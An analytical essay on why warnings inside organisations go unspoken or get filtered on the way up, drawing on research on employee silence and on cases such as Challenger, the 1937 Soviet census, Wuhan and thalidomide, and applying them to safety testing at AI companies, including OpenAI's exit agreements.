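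Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 thought that colleagues also knew about the problem and were just as uneasy about raising it. The interviewees were all part-time MBA students who had volunteered, so their answers are weak evidence of how common silence is in general, but better evidence of the reasons people give for it. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* summarises later work by Morrison and others, which combined a laboratory experiment with two surveys and found that feeling powerless plays a key part in employees' silence.

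Some employees stay silent because of beliefs they have never tested. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation, followed by surveys, to study what people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or out of place. *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a post on the blog From the pages, lists the five beliefs they identified. Roughly put, they are:

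- criticising a piece of work will offend whoever is behind it;
- one needs solid data or a solution before speaking;
- one should not bypass the boss;
- one should not embarrass the boss;
- speaking up harms a career.

Requiring employees to have solid data before they raise a concern would rule out most warnings about AI, because nobody has solid data on a catastrophe that has not happened. Managers made much the same demand of the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A rule against bypassing the boss leaves employees with no way to pass a warning up when the boss is blocking it.

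People who believe that speaking up is risky do not necessarily feel afraid. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". Someone who never speaks up never finds out whether the belief is true. *Context, Implicit Theories, and Silence Motives* mentions a proposal that people pick up such beliefs early in life. If so, new employees bring them to the job, and a manager who has never punished anyone may still hear nothing. In some companies, though, the belief is correct because speaking up does harm careers.

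In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but they had more on record, probably because their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. A research assistant who hadn't seen the error figures ranked the units by how openly staff talked, and the ranking closely matched the number of errors detected. The sample was small, and nobody could count unreported errors. Edmondson later studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and defined psychological safety as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Teams with more of it were more willing to discuss errors and ask for help.

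### When everyone disagrees in private

Some employees go beyond silence and praise what they privately doubt. In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken imagine a naked chief executive whose staff compliment the outfit but talk about the nakedness in private. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting in public what one wants or thinks because of social pressure.

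Kuran used thresholds to explain how the members of a group can all hide what they believe and then suddenly stop hiding it. Suppose ten testers all privately believe that a model is unsafe to release, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. The boldest will speak without waiting for anyone, the next two will each speak once two colleagues have, and the other seven have thresholds of three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine. The boldest tester speaks, but one objection isn't enough to prompt anyone else, so the leader sees one objector and nine people who seem content.

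Now suppose that one of the two testers who needed to hear two colleagues object needs to hear only one. That tester joins the boldest, and the two of them bring in the third. Three speakers bring in the fourth, and so on until all ten have objected, though no one's private opinion has changed. But if the company fires the boldest tester, or makes that person a little more cautious, nobody speaks.

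Kuran thought this helped to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. Nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand, so the model can explain a sudden revolt afterwards but is not much use for predicting one. It still gives a leader a reason not to assume that nine quiet people agree.

### What silence tells a leader

The more likely staff are to report a danger, the more their silence should reassure leaders. Suppose one model in ten is seriously dangerous, staff always notice the danger, and they never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. If staff report a real danger 90% of the time, they stay silent on 10 dangerous models and all 900 safe ones. A leader who hears nothing about a model should therefore put the chance that it is dangerous at 10 in 910, or about 1.1%.

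If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and staff report only 20% of real dangers, they stay silent about 80 dangerous models and all 900 safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous, given silence, is then 80 in 980, or about 8.2%, only slightly below the 10% the leader started with. In general, if the prior chance of danger is *p* and staff report a share *r* of real dangers, the chance after silence is *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

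A leader who knows that staff rarely speak up can allow for it. It is much worse to believe that they report 90% of dangers when they report only 20%, because the leader will then put the risk at less than a seventh of its true size. This mistake is easy to make because an unreported danger leaves no trace until something goes wrong. The hospital study shows how misleading the number of reports can be.

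Having more testers helps if they decide independently whether to speak up. Among ten such testers, each with a 20% chance of speaking up, at least one would do so 89% of the time. But if they are watching each other, as in Kuran's example, the leader may learn little more from the silence of ten testers than from the silence of one.

### Losing a warning one layer at a time

A warning can be lost even after someone voices it. The economists Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), argued that much of what people at the bottom of a large organisation know never reaches the top. Nobody at the top could read everything, so each official has to choose what to pass on, and their own interests tend to influence that choice.

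Small losses compound as information moves up through management. If five layers of managers each pass on 80% of what they receive, about 33% of the original information (0.8⁵) reaches the top. Downs used a harsher example with seven levels, in which officials each drop half of what they hear and only 1/64 reaches the top.

The same arithmetic applies when managers soften a warning. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will help someone do serious damage, and five managers in turn each lower the figure by a fifth. The chief executive hears 3.3%, even though each manager made only a modest adjustment and could honestly call it putting the result in context.

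Leaders who expect managers to soften warnings can correct for it, as Downs noted, but they may misjudge how much to correct, as China's leaders did with the 1958 harvest. In the AI example, a chief executive who assumed that three managers had softened the estimate, when five had, would raise it from 3.3% to only about 6.4%.

Warnings lost on the way up add to the effect of self-censorship. If staff report 90% of real dangers but only a third of those reports get through, leaders hear about roughly 30% of the dangers. Hearing nothing should then lower their estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to about 7.3%. Leaders who know their staff are candid, but assume every report reaches them, would lower it to 1.1%.

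This multiplication assumes that each layer decides separately whether to pass a warning on. In practice, a written result that plainly crosses a threshold may pass through all five layers unchanged, while a hunch is dropped at the first. Many AI companies also have fewer layers than a ministry. With three layers and the same rate of loss at each, about half the warnings would get through, so a single obstructive manager may matter more than the length of the chain.

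### Why an honest boss gets yes-men

Tullock and Downs assumed that officials shade their reports to suit themselves. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that a boss who only wants good work can cause this by accident. In the basic set-up, as described in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a boss wants to know some number, such as the chance that a model will help with a cyberattack. An employee can work hard and get a good estimate, or slack and get a poor one. The boss also has a rough estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's effort only by how close the two estimates are.

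An employee who doesn't know what the boss thinks does best by answering honestly, because both are estimating the same number and an honest answer is the best guess at the boss's estimate. But if the employee has some idea of the boss's view, leaning towards it pays better. If the tests point to 10% and the boss has hinted at 2%, the answer that pays best is somewhere in between. The conformity in this model comes from rewarding effort, not from fear or the boss's vanity. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest.

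In reply, *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that a firm can get both hard work and the truth with a suitably designed contract. But ordinary performance reviews are far from optimal contracts.

*Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* (2001) argues that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government. This may be right for mistakes that customers notice quickly, but a company that underestimates the risk of a rare catastrophe can make money for years before anyone finds out, and bankruptcy afterwards offers little protection.

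AI safety testing fits Prendergast's assumption well because an uneventful release doesn't show how likely a disaster was. The company therefore has little to judge the tester's work by except what colleagues and managers already believed. An easy precaution that follows from the model is for the boss not to say what answer they expect until the tester has reported.

### Nokia's late phones

At the end of 2007 Nokia made half of all the smartphones sold in the world, but by 2013 it was selling its phone business to Microsoft. For *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) conducted 76 interviews with Nokia's managers and engineers and some outside experts to find out what had gone wrong inside the company.

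Nokia's top managers knew about the threat from the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and the chief executive raised touch screens at every executive meeting. But they misjudged how fast their own company could produce the software to compete, and middle managers, who knew better, mostly didn't tell them.

Many interviewees were afraid to report bad news. They described a chairman who shouted at people "at the top of his lungs" and an executive who hit the table so hard that fruit flew off it. One manager remembered a supervisor telling staff to move the data points on a chart to make it look better, then presenting the chart to higher executives. Others hid poor usability test results. A unit that expected to miss a deadline would wait for another unit to admit a delay first, then quietly take six extra weeks. This is close to Kuran's idea of thresholds, in which people speak up only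 once enough others have.

An executive recalled that products came out one or two years late but "were never late" in conversation, because people always said they were a month or two from ready. As a result, nobody at the top started improvements that would have taken six months.

The executives also filtered out some of the bad news themselves. They pressured anyone who raised a problem until that person gave in, and they favoured newcomers who promised more. A software manager who called the schedule impossible lost responsibilities to people who said yes. A few wealthy, long-serving managers spoke frankly, but colleagues and executives sidelined or dismissed them.

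One middle manager compared hiding a problem to putting off the dentist, because it would obviously hurt more later. Prendergast's employee, who calculates what serves their interests best, would not hide a problem in that situation. If fear works this way, it can silence people even when they would benefit from speaking up.

The interviews took place from late 2012 to early 2014, when the outcome was already known, and middle managers had an interest in blaming frightening bosses. To check for this bias, Vuori and Huy asked people at different levels about the same events and found documents from the time that mentioned fear or a lack of courage. They also sent a summary to 331 former managers. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main findings, although people who disagreed may not have replied. A study of one company, with no comparison, can't show how much of the company's decline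 was due to fear, and Vuori and Huy do not claim that fear was the only cause.

These cases suggest where the problem should be worst. On a flight deck, a false report has immediate consequences, whereas in a business a lie can go unnoticed for months. Nokia's executives were also easy to mislead because, by their own account, they did not understand software. Frontier AI companies often have researchers among their leaders, so this part of the comparison is weaker. But an executive who understands the technology still depends on other people to run the tests, and a model's dangerous ability is not visible in the way a phone's clumsy menu is.

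### What reviewers hear about safety tests

An AI company could try to bypass its own chain of command by bringing in outsiders. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) discuss reviews in which an independent firm checks whether a company is following its published safety framework. They note that employees sometimes tell a reviewer what they have not told senior management, but they also list self-censorship among the main limits of such reviews.

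The reasons Homewood and colleagues give overlap with those in Milliken's interviews. Employees may fear retaliation from managers or peers, or think that nothing will change. Homewood and colleagues add a financial motive, citing an experiment in which groups behaved more dishonestly when they shared a reward. The release of a new model or a rise in the company's value could work as a shared reward, since one person's candour may leave every colleague worse off. Legal worries are another reason. A review showing that the company knew of a harm and did nothing could support a later negligence claim, and employees who have signed confidentiality agreements may not be sure what they can tell an outsider. All this evidence comes from research on auditing and on other workplaces, so it shows what could happen at an AI company but not how often it does.

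The design of the review also affects whether warnings come out. In the most basic version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer looks only at structural information, such as organisation charts and public documents, so employees who would have answered a direct question are never asked one. The more ambitious version adds staff interviews.

Safety frameworks leave room to soften a warning even when everyone speaks up. A tester might write that a model completed an attack in 3 of 20 attempts. The team's summary might call this limited success under artificial conditions, and the safety committee might then read that the model is below the threshold. All three statements could be true. Homewood and colleagues point out that key commitments in safety frameworks can be subjective. OpenAI, for example, described the risk thresholds in its first framework as "speculative". A vaguer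 threshold gives each author more freedom to describe a result as falling below it.

A clean review may therefore mean only that nobody reported a breach, so how much it should reassure anyone depends on how likely the reviewer was to hear of one. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, anonymous surveys and clearer rules about confidentiality, which should all raise that chance. They also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaches, but this could backfire if the reviewer learns about breaches mainly from employees, because a bonus for compliance would give them a financial reason to keep quiet.

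### Why leaders still have to filter

A manager could fairly object that most alarms are minor or wrong, and that passing them all on would bury the few that matter. The example above assumed no false alarms. Suppose candid staff report 90% of real dangers but also raise an alarm about 20% of safe models. Out of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, they give 90 correct warnings and 180 mistaken ones, so two-thirds of their warnings are wrong.

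Candour can also make each warning less credible. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and cautious staff report only 20% of the dangerous models and raise false alarms about 2% of the safe ones. They would give 20 correct warnings and 18 mistaken ones, so just over half of their warnings would be right. Candid staff might catch 70 more dangerous models but raise 162 more false alarms, so only a third of their warnings would be right. That is a little over two extra false alarms for each extra dangerous model caught. This trade-off is worthwhile if a false alarm means a few days of retesting and a missed danger could mean an attack on a power grid. It would be harder to defend if every alarm held up a release for months.

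So somebody has to sort the warnings, and how they do it matters. Suppose one manager examines the evidence and stops 80% of the false alarms but also 10% of the correct warnings. Another dislikes bad news and stops 80% of all warnings, correct or not.

| | Correct warnings that reach the leader | False alarms that reach the leader | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 90 | 180 | 33% |
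| Manager who examines the evidence | 81 | 36 | 69% |
| Manager who dislikes bad news | 18 | 36 | 33% |

The warnings that the first manager passes up are twice as reliable as the ones that came in, and few real ones are lost. The second manager stops four fifths of the real warnings, and the ones that get through are no more reliable than before. A busy leader may well prefer the second manager, who sends up 54 warnings instead of 117. The leader will find it hard to tell the two apart without having someone outside the reporting chain recheck a sample of the warnings each manager stopped.

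## How other organisations stopped a warning, and one that did not

Nokia's managers mostly kept their bad news to themselves. In other organisations people reported it, but someone above them stopped it. The Soviet government arrested the statisticians who had produced an unwelcome population count. NASA managers made engineers prove that a launch was dangerous. Officials in Wuhan kept doctors' cases out of a system built to report them to Beijing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was the exception. One of its reviewers held up a harmful drug for more than a year, with her superiors' support.

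### Arresting the statisticians

On 6 January 1937, the Soviet Union held its first census in ten years. Stalin had publicly put the population at 168 million in January 1934, about 8 million more than his statisticians' estimate. *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* (Tolts, 2001) reports that Stalin later told the head of the statistical administration that he, Stalin, knew which figure to give. In December 1935 he claimed a natural increase of about 3 million a year. Together, his claims implied a population of about 177 million by the time of the census, but the census counted 162 million. Stalin's figures had hidden the deaths from forced collectivisation and the famine of 1932 and 1933, which killed about 7 million people by one estimate that Tolts cites.

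Ivan Kraval', who ran the census, sent the results to Stalin and the premier, Vyacheslav Molotov, on 11 February. The published extract from his *Report on the Census* (Kraval', 1937) shows how he softened the warning. He admitted that the count was "significantly lower" than expected, but blamed badly run registry offices for inflating the earlier figures. He then pointed out that the towns had doubled in size and that the population was growing faster than in England, Germany, France or the United States. The worst news came near the end of the extract, which does not mention famine. There he described "unfavourable indices of population movement" in farming regions that had resisted collectivisation. The rural population of Dnepropetrovsk region had fallen by 26.3%.

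This did not save him. In September *Pravda* published a government statement accusing the census of "crude violations of the principles of statistical science", according to von Geldern, in *The Lost Census*. Between 1937 and 1939 the state executed three successive heads of the statistical administration and arrested many of their colleagues. It kept the results secret until the late 1980s. (Dismissal is a milder method, and several US officials lost their posts in 2025 after their agencies produced unwelcome findings.)

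The leaders hardly needed a census to learn about the famine. Merridale (1996), in *The 1937 census and the limits of Stalinist rule*, points to documents showing how much the police had reported about it and how many pleas for help had gone to Moscow. Merridale thinks the government suppressed the census largely because it was evidence of the famine deaths. Stalin already had the number, so the arrests kept it only from the public and the rest of the world.

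The government blamed sabotage. A Soviet text in *Duty of the Whole People*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, accuses "enemies of the people" of telling enumerators to strike out anyone who was away from home on census night, such as railwaymen on a night shift. Omitting such people would have been a real flaw, but demographers who later studied the archives put the undercount at only 0.4 to 0.5%, or about a twentieth of the gap. Tolts writes in *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census* that even this may be too high, because the instructions also allowed enumerators to count some people twice.

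The government held another census in January 1939, under new managers who knew what had happened to the old ones. Stalin announced the total before the results were in. The managers then added people from unreliable check forms and raised the count by another 1%. They also reassigned the forms of about 759,000 prisoners in Russian camps to Ukraine and Kazakhstan to hide the losses there. The prisoners assigned to Kazakhstan made up 6.1% of its official population.

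| Date | Official figure | Statisticians' figure or later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 1934 | 168 million | 160.5 million |
| January 1937 | none published | 162.0 million counted |
| January 1939 | 170.6 million | 167.6 to 168.9 million |

By the lowest of these estimates, the population in 1939 was still below the figure Stalin had claimed five years earlier. Suppressing the 1937 count also did the government some harm abroad. Time reported in 1939 that the missing figures and statisticians had raised doubts about Soviet strength, just as Moscow was negotiating a pact with London and Paris.

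### Why a ruler might want a worse adviser

A government that executes three chief statisticians in a row will end up with worse statisticians. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained why a ruler might accept such a loss in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a dictator chooses a chief minister, or vizier, whom an enemy may later try to recruit for a coup. The vizier gains from joining the coup if it succeeds but suffers heavily if it fails. A competent vizier is better at judging whether the dictator is weak enough to fall, and so is more dangerous to employ.

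In an invented example, joining a successful coup is worth 10 to the vizier, joining a failed one is worth −30, and staying loyal is worth 0 either way. Treason is then worthwhile only if the vizier is more than 75% sure the coup will succeed. If the dictator is equally likely to be weak or strong, a vizier who judges his strength correctly 70% of the time is never sure enough and always stays loyal, while one who is right 90% of the time defects whenever the dictator looks weak. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators give up competence to get loyalty, and that weak and vulnerable dictators do so most.

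Even if the dictator in this model isn't vain and doesn't dislike bad news, some warnings are never given because mediocre advisers are worse at noticing danger. The model fits Peng Dehuai, whose ministry controlled the army at the time of Lushan, better than it fits a census chief who could not have led a coup. A chief executive may face a weaker version of the problem, because a board considering a replacement would listen to the most capable deputies.

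### Official growth and night-time lights

The 1937 census is a single case from one of the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez looked for the same habit across most of the world, using satellite measurements of night-time light from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. Light generally increases as an economy grows, and governments cannot alter the satellite measurements.

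Martínez compared changes in light with changes in reported GDP, and checked whether the relationship varied with Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties. The same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in more authoritarian countries. If light tracks growth equally well everywhere, honest reporting would not produce this difference. He estimated that autocracies overstated their annual growth by as much as 35%. At that rate, true growth of 2% a year would be reported as 2.7%, and after twenty years an economy that had grown by 49% would appear to have grown by 70%.

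To test whether autocracies just produce more output for each extra lamp, Martínez allowed for differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and the quality of statistical offices, and the pattern remained. The timing also points to exaggeration. The gap was larger in years of low growth, when governments had more to hide, and it appeared once countries had become too rich for certain foreign aid and no longer gained by looking poor. It was also confined to the parts of GDP that rely on government information and that outsiders can't easily check.

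The lights do not show who inflated the figures. A president may have ordered it, or each layer of officials may have rounded up a little, as the provinces did in China in 1958.

### Asking engineers to prove the danger

The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets for NASA, warned people who had the power to act, and nobody threatened them. They warned about the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between the segments of each rocket. On several flights, hot gas had got past the first of the two rings in a joint, which engineers called blow-by. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers working on the problem, had written six months earlier that it could lead to "a catastrophe of the highest order".

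On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for Challenger's launch the next morning. The coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C), had produced the worst blow-by so far. Cold stiffens rubber, and Boisjoly compared using a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers and executives advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

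The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed what happened next. George Hardy, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, said something close to "when do you want me to launch, next April?" Someone pointed out that blow-by had also occurred at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that it had been much worse on the colder flight. NASA asked him to quantify the risk, and he couldn't.

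Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior executive present, told Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives, including Lund, then reversed the recommendation. Lund later told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready."

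The engineers could not have proved this. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals did not fail, so a proof that they all would have failed would have been wrong. When the evidence fits both a small risk and a large one, whoever has the burden of proof loses the argument. Thiokol's executives called the data inconclusive and recommended launching, although under the usual rule inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait.

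That night also allows an unusually clean comparison of how NASA's managers treated an unwelcome report and a welcome one. Thiokol gave them two opposite recommendations a few hours apart, on nearly the same data. They argued at length with the first, which was against launching. When Thiokol then recommended launch, they asked for comments and for the recommendation in writing. Mulloy said that he routinely questioned contractors' conclusions, and Hardy thought the discussion was no different from many others. Neither statement explains why the managers questioned the recommendation to launch so much less.

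The engineers had a stronger argument than the one they used. The Presidential Commission found that the managers had looked only at flights with O-ring damage, which had happened at both high and low temperatures. When the undamaged flights are included, there was damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, compared with all four at 63°F or below.

The warning also stopped too low in the organisation. Late that night Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about rough seas in the booster recovery area, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered that matter settled at his own level. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The launch director agreed, though he had approved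 the launch and would want to believe that.

Silence also helped stop the warning. When Thiokol came back on the line, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Thiokol engineer Brian Russell said in Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) that he still regrets not telling NASA there was a dissenting view. Challenger broke apart shortly after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

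### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman reported that before the accident, working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The estimates for the shuttle's main engines were less neatly split by rank. NASA's management again gave a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, but engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100. The manufacturer's engineers were more optimistic than NASA's engineers at Marshall, so commercial interest as well as seniority may have influenced the estimates.

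The 24 flights without a loss that reassured managers were very weak evidence that the risk was low. If the true risk were 1 in 100, there would be a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. At 1 in 25, the historical failure rate that a range safety officer had calculated for solid rockets, the chance would be 38%. The shuttle flew 135 times and lost two crews, a rate of about 1 in 68.

The managers also misread the damage. Hot gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which rings failed in tests, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that if a bridge is built to carry a load without cracking, and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor. He left open whether NASA's management believed its own figures or gave them for other people's benefit.

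### What Thiokol did to its engineers

Thiokol acted against its engineers only after they had told outsiders what happened. When Mulloy told a closed hearing that everyone had agreed the temperature was no problem, Allan McDonald, the engineers' supervisor, said from the back of the room that Thiokol had first advised against launching. Thiokol soon moved McDonald and Boisjoly to jobs with no NASA contact. A Thiokol executive told two senators that the company had not meant this as punishment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*. But the company's chairman had just told a newspaper that it did not pay people to "wander around the country gossiping with people" and that things would be different once the inquiry was over.

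More than 30 senators protested, and a congressman introduced a resolution that threatened Thiokol's future NASA contracts. The company then made McDonald a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joint, KPBS (2021) reports. Congress had this leverage because some of Thiokol's income was public money. The pressure helped Boisjoly less. In *Post-Disaster Treatment*, he describes isolation and a hostile workplace during the same redesign.

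### Going round the reporting system in Wuhan

Thiokol's objection had to pass through several managers to reach the launch director. China had tried to remove that problem from disease control. *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses*, by Lv, Luo and Duckett, describes how the country set out to centralise early reporting after the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003, which local officials had been slow to report. From 2004 hospitals could enter a case on a computer and officials in Beijing would see it within hours. In July 2019 more than 8,200 officials took part in an online drill. Gao Fu, the head of China's Center for Disease Control (CDC), said there would never be another SARS incident.

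The system worked for bird flu and plague, and it had a category for pneumonia of unknown cause. But hospitals also answered to the local party, and they had come to ask local health officials before reporting anything awkward. When doctors in Wuhan began seeing strange pneumonia cases in December 2019, those officials kept the cases out of the national system, according to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted. Local offices had counted 25 cases by 30 December, but the first cases weren't entered in the system until 3 January.

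On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, heard that seven SARS patients from a seafood market were in quarantine, according to China Change's *The Regret of Wuhan* (2020). He warned former classmates in a private chat, and the message spread. The police later made him sign a reprimand for spreading false statements. According to the International Bar Association's *Wuhan's whistleblowers*, hospital authorities also summoned his colleague Ai Fen and told her not to discuss the illness with anyone, even her husband. Li caught the virus and died in February 2020.

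From 3 January, Wuhan's health commission counted a patient only if that person had been to the market or in close contact with someone who had. This rule protected the theory that the market was the source, because it excluded patients with no link to the market, who would have been evidence of wider spread. Doctors also needed approval from above before reporting a case. For most of the first half of January, officials announced no new infections. They reported four on 18 January, 17 the next day and 136 the day after, and closed off the city on 23 January.

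It is unclear when Beijing first heard of the outbreak. The New York Times investigation says that the central health authorities learned of it from two leaked documents. Nautilus' *What Really Inflamed the Coronavirus Epidemic* says that Wuhan's CDC had notified its superiors the day before the leak. The political scientist Dali Yang writes in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (2026) that Gao found out from social media on 30 December. The last two accounts could both be true if Wuhan's notice had not reached Gao.

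Either way, Beijing knew by New Year's Eve, so the bypassed system cannot explain the three weeks that followed. Yang argues that China did not lack data. Several laboratories had sequenced the virus, and Wuhan decided on 31 December to close the market. In Yang's account, officials and experts gave too much weight to the market and too little to possible spread between people. Some of this was honest misjudgement, but the narrow counting rule hid the cases that would have corrected it, and the reprimands gave doctors a reason not to mention them.

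One study estimated that acting a week earlier in mid-January could have cut infections by two-thirds, and another that acting three weeks earlier might have prevented 95% of China's cases. Both studies estimate the effect of earlier action, which can't be credited to Li's message alone because officials could have read it and still waited.

Beijing dismissed two health officials and then the party secretaries of Wuhan and Hubei. Xi Jinping admitted in February 2020 that some places had responded in confusion, and called for fixing "weak links" in the system. Yang notes that this directed attention to laws and equipment, and away from the incentives that had made officials hide the outbreak. The two most important new laws did not come until 2025.

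### The reviewer who could say no

Frances Kelsey joined the FDA in 1960. One of her first assignments was an American company's application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. Under the law at the time, the company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey and her colleagues thought the safety data were poor, so she told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. When the company sent more material, she told it that the application was still incomplete.

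In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal that linked thalidomide to nerve damage. She asked the company for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company called, wrote and visited repeatedly, and complained to her superiors, who backed her. That November doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the manufacturer withdrew it there. It had affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases, some from samples the company had given doctors as a trial. In 1962 President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and Congress ended the rule that let a drug go on sale by default.

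Kelsey's position differed from Boisjoly's in ways that had little to do with courage. The law required the company to show that its drug was safe, so weak data counted against approval. She could stop the process herself, without persuading four executives or a launch director, and her employer had no drug to sell. At an AI company, a safety tester's employer usually wants the release, and the tester has to persuade someone else to delay it.

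Kelsey's superiors could still have overruled her or moved her to other work, as a company with a launch date might have done. They had many chances to, because for most of that time she had no proof that the drug was dangerous and could say only that nobody had shown it was safe.

### Warnings that nobody remembers

These cases are famous because the critics turned out to be right. If engineers object before 100 launches and three of those launches end in disaster, a history of disasters will include three vindicated engineers and leave out the other 97. The managers made the same mistake with the O-rings when they looked only at the flights with damage. Mulloy testified that his team handled many problems that never reached Aldrich, but he did not say how many of those involved an engineer who wanted to stop a launch and was wrong.

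Successful warnings are also missing from the record, because a justified delay to a launch looks much like a needless one. The only reason we know Kelsey prevented a disaster is that other countries sold the drug. A reviewer who delays a good medicine by a year may also cause deaths, but nobody can tell which patients died because of the delay.

People also judge critics more leniently once events have proved them right. Li thought the disease was SARS. Some of Thiokol's engineers expected an explosion on the launch pad and felt relieved when Challenger cleared the tower. Kelsey had worried about poor data and nerve damage before she asked about pregnancy. All of them were right about the danger in general, but if nothing had gone wrong, people would probably have held the details against them.

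A fair sample would have to start with warnings rather than disasters. Researchers could take every objection that staff raised in, say, ten years of launch reviews or drug applications, including those that leaders accepted. For each, they would need to record how strong the evidence was, what leaders had wanted to hear, how leaders treated the person who objected, and what happened afterwards. Someone who did not know the outcome should judge the evidence. Disasters are rare, so the study would also have to count near misses, such as a damaged O-ring. Anonymous surveys could pick up some warnings that people never gave.

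An organisation's records may omit problems that its staff know about. Aldrich told the commission that the booster team did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never appeared in the log where he would have seen it. A researcher who relied on that log would underestimate the risk.

Some conclusions don't depend on how the cases were chosen. The launch director did not know about Thiokol's objection, which would have been a fault in the process even if Challenger had landed safely. It was also wrong to treat inconclusive data as a reason to fly. One example is enough to show that officials can bypass a reporting system designed to stop them from doing so. Martínez's result is even safer from selection bias because he included nearly every country, not just those where someone had exposed a lie, though he measured official statistics rather than the treatment of critics.

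The famous cases cannot show how often an overruled critic is right, or how much more often disasters happen in organisations that punish critics. An AI executive who overrules a safety tester may be repeating Thiokol's mistake or making one of the many similar decisions that turn out fine and nobody writes about.

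## How AI companies have treated employees who warned

No public inquiry has examined how an AI company treats its critics, whereas a presidential commission examined the Challenger launch. Most of the evidence is former employees' accounts of why they think they lost their jobs, and companies' denials, which give no details. OpenAI's exit agreements are the exception, because a journalist obtained the documents and the chief executive admitted that part of them was wrong.

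### Paying people not to criticise

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. His exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company for life. He refused to sign, which put at risk nearly $2 million in equity, an amount he estimated at about 85% of his family's wealth.

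Kelsey Piper explained the arrangement in Vox that May. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. When they left, it told them by letter that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep the units they had already earned. By signing, they promised not to criticise OpenAI and not to reveal that they had made this promise. One person who asked for time to consult a lawyer was told that the deadline was seven days. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales where they could exchange units for cash, so someone who kept the units might never be able to sell them.

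Because OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements were secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former safety researcher avoided criticising the company because they were satisfied or because they had signed an agreement.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity and carried Altman's signature. He may have signed them without reading them in full, so they don't prove that he knew about the clause, but they do show that it was part of the company's legal structure.

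Within a week of the first article, OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. It kept agreements in which it had made the same promise to the employee. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Nobody has shown that OpenAI ever carried out the threat, but it didn't need to if people signed. It is not known how many of those who signed would otherwise have criticised the company.

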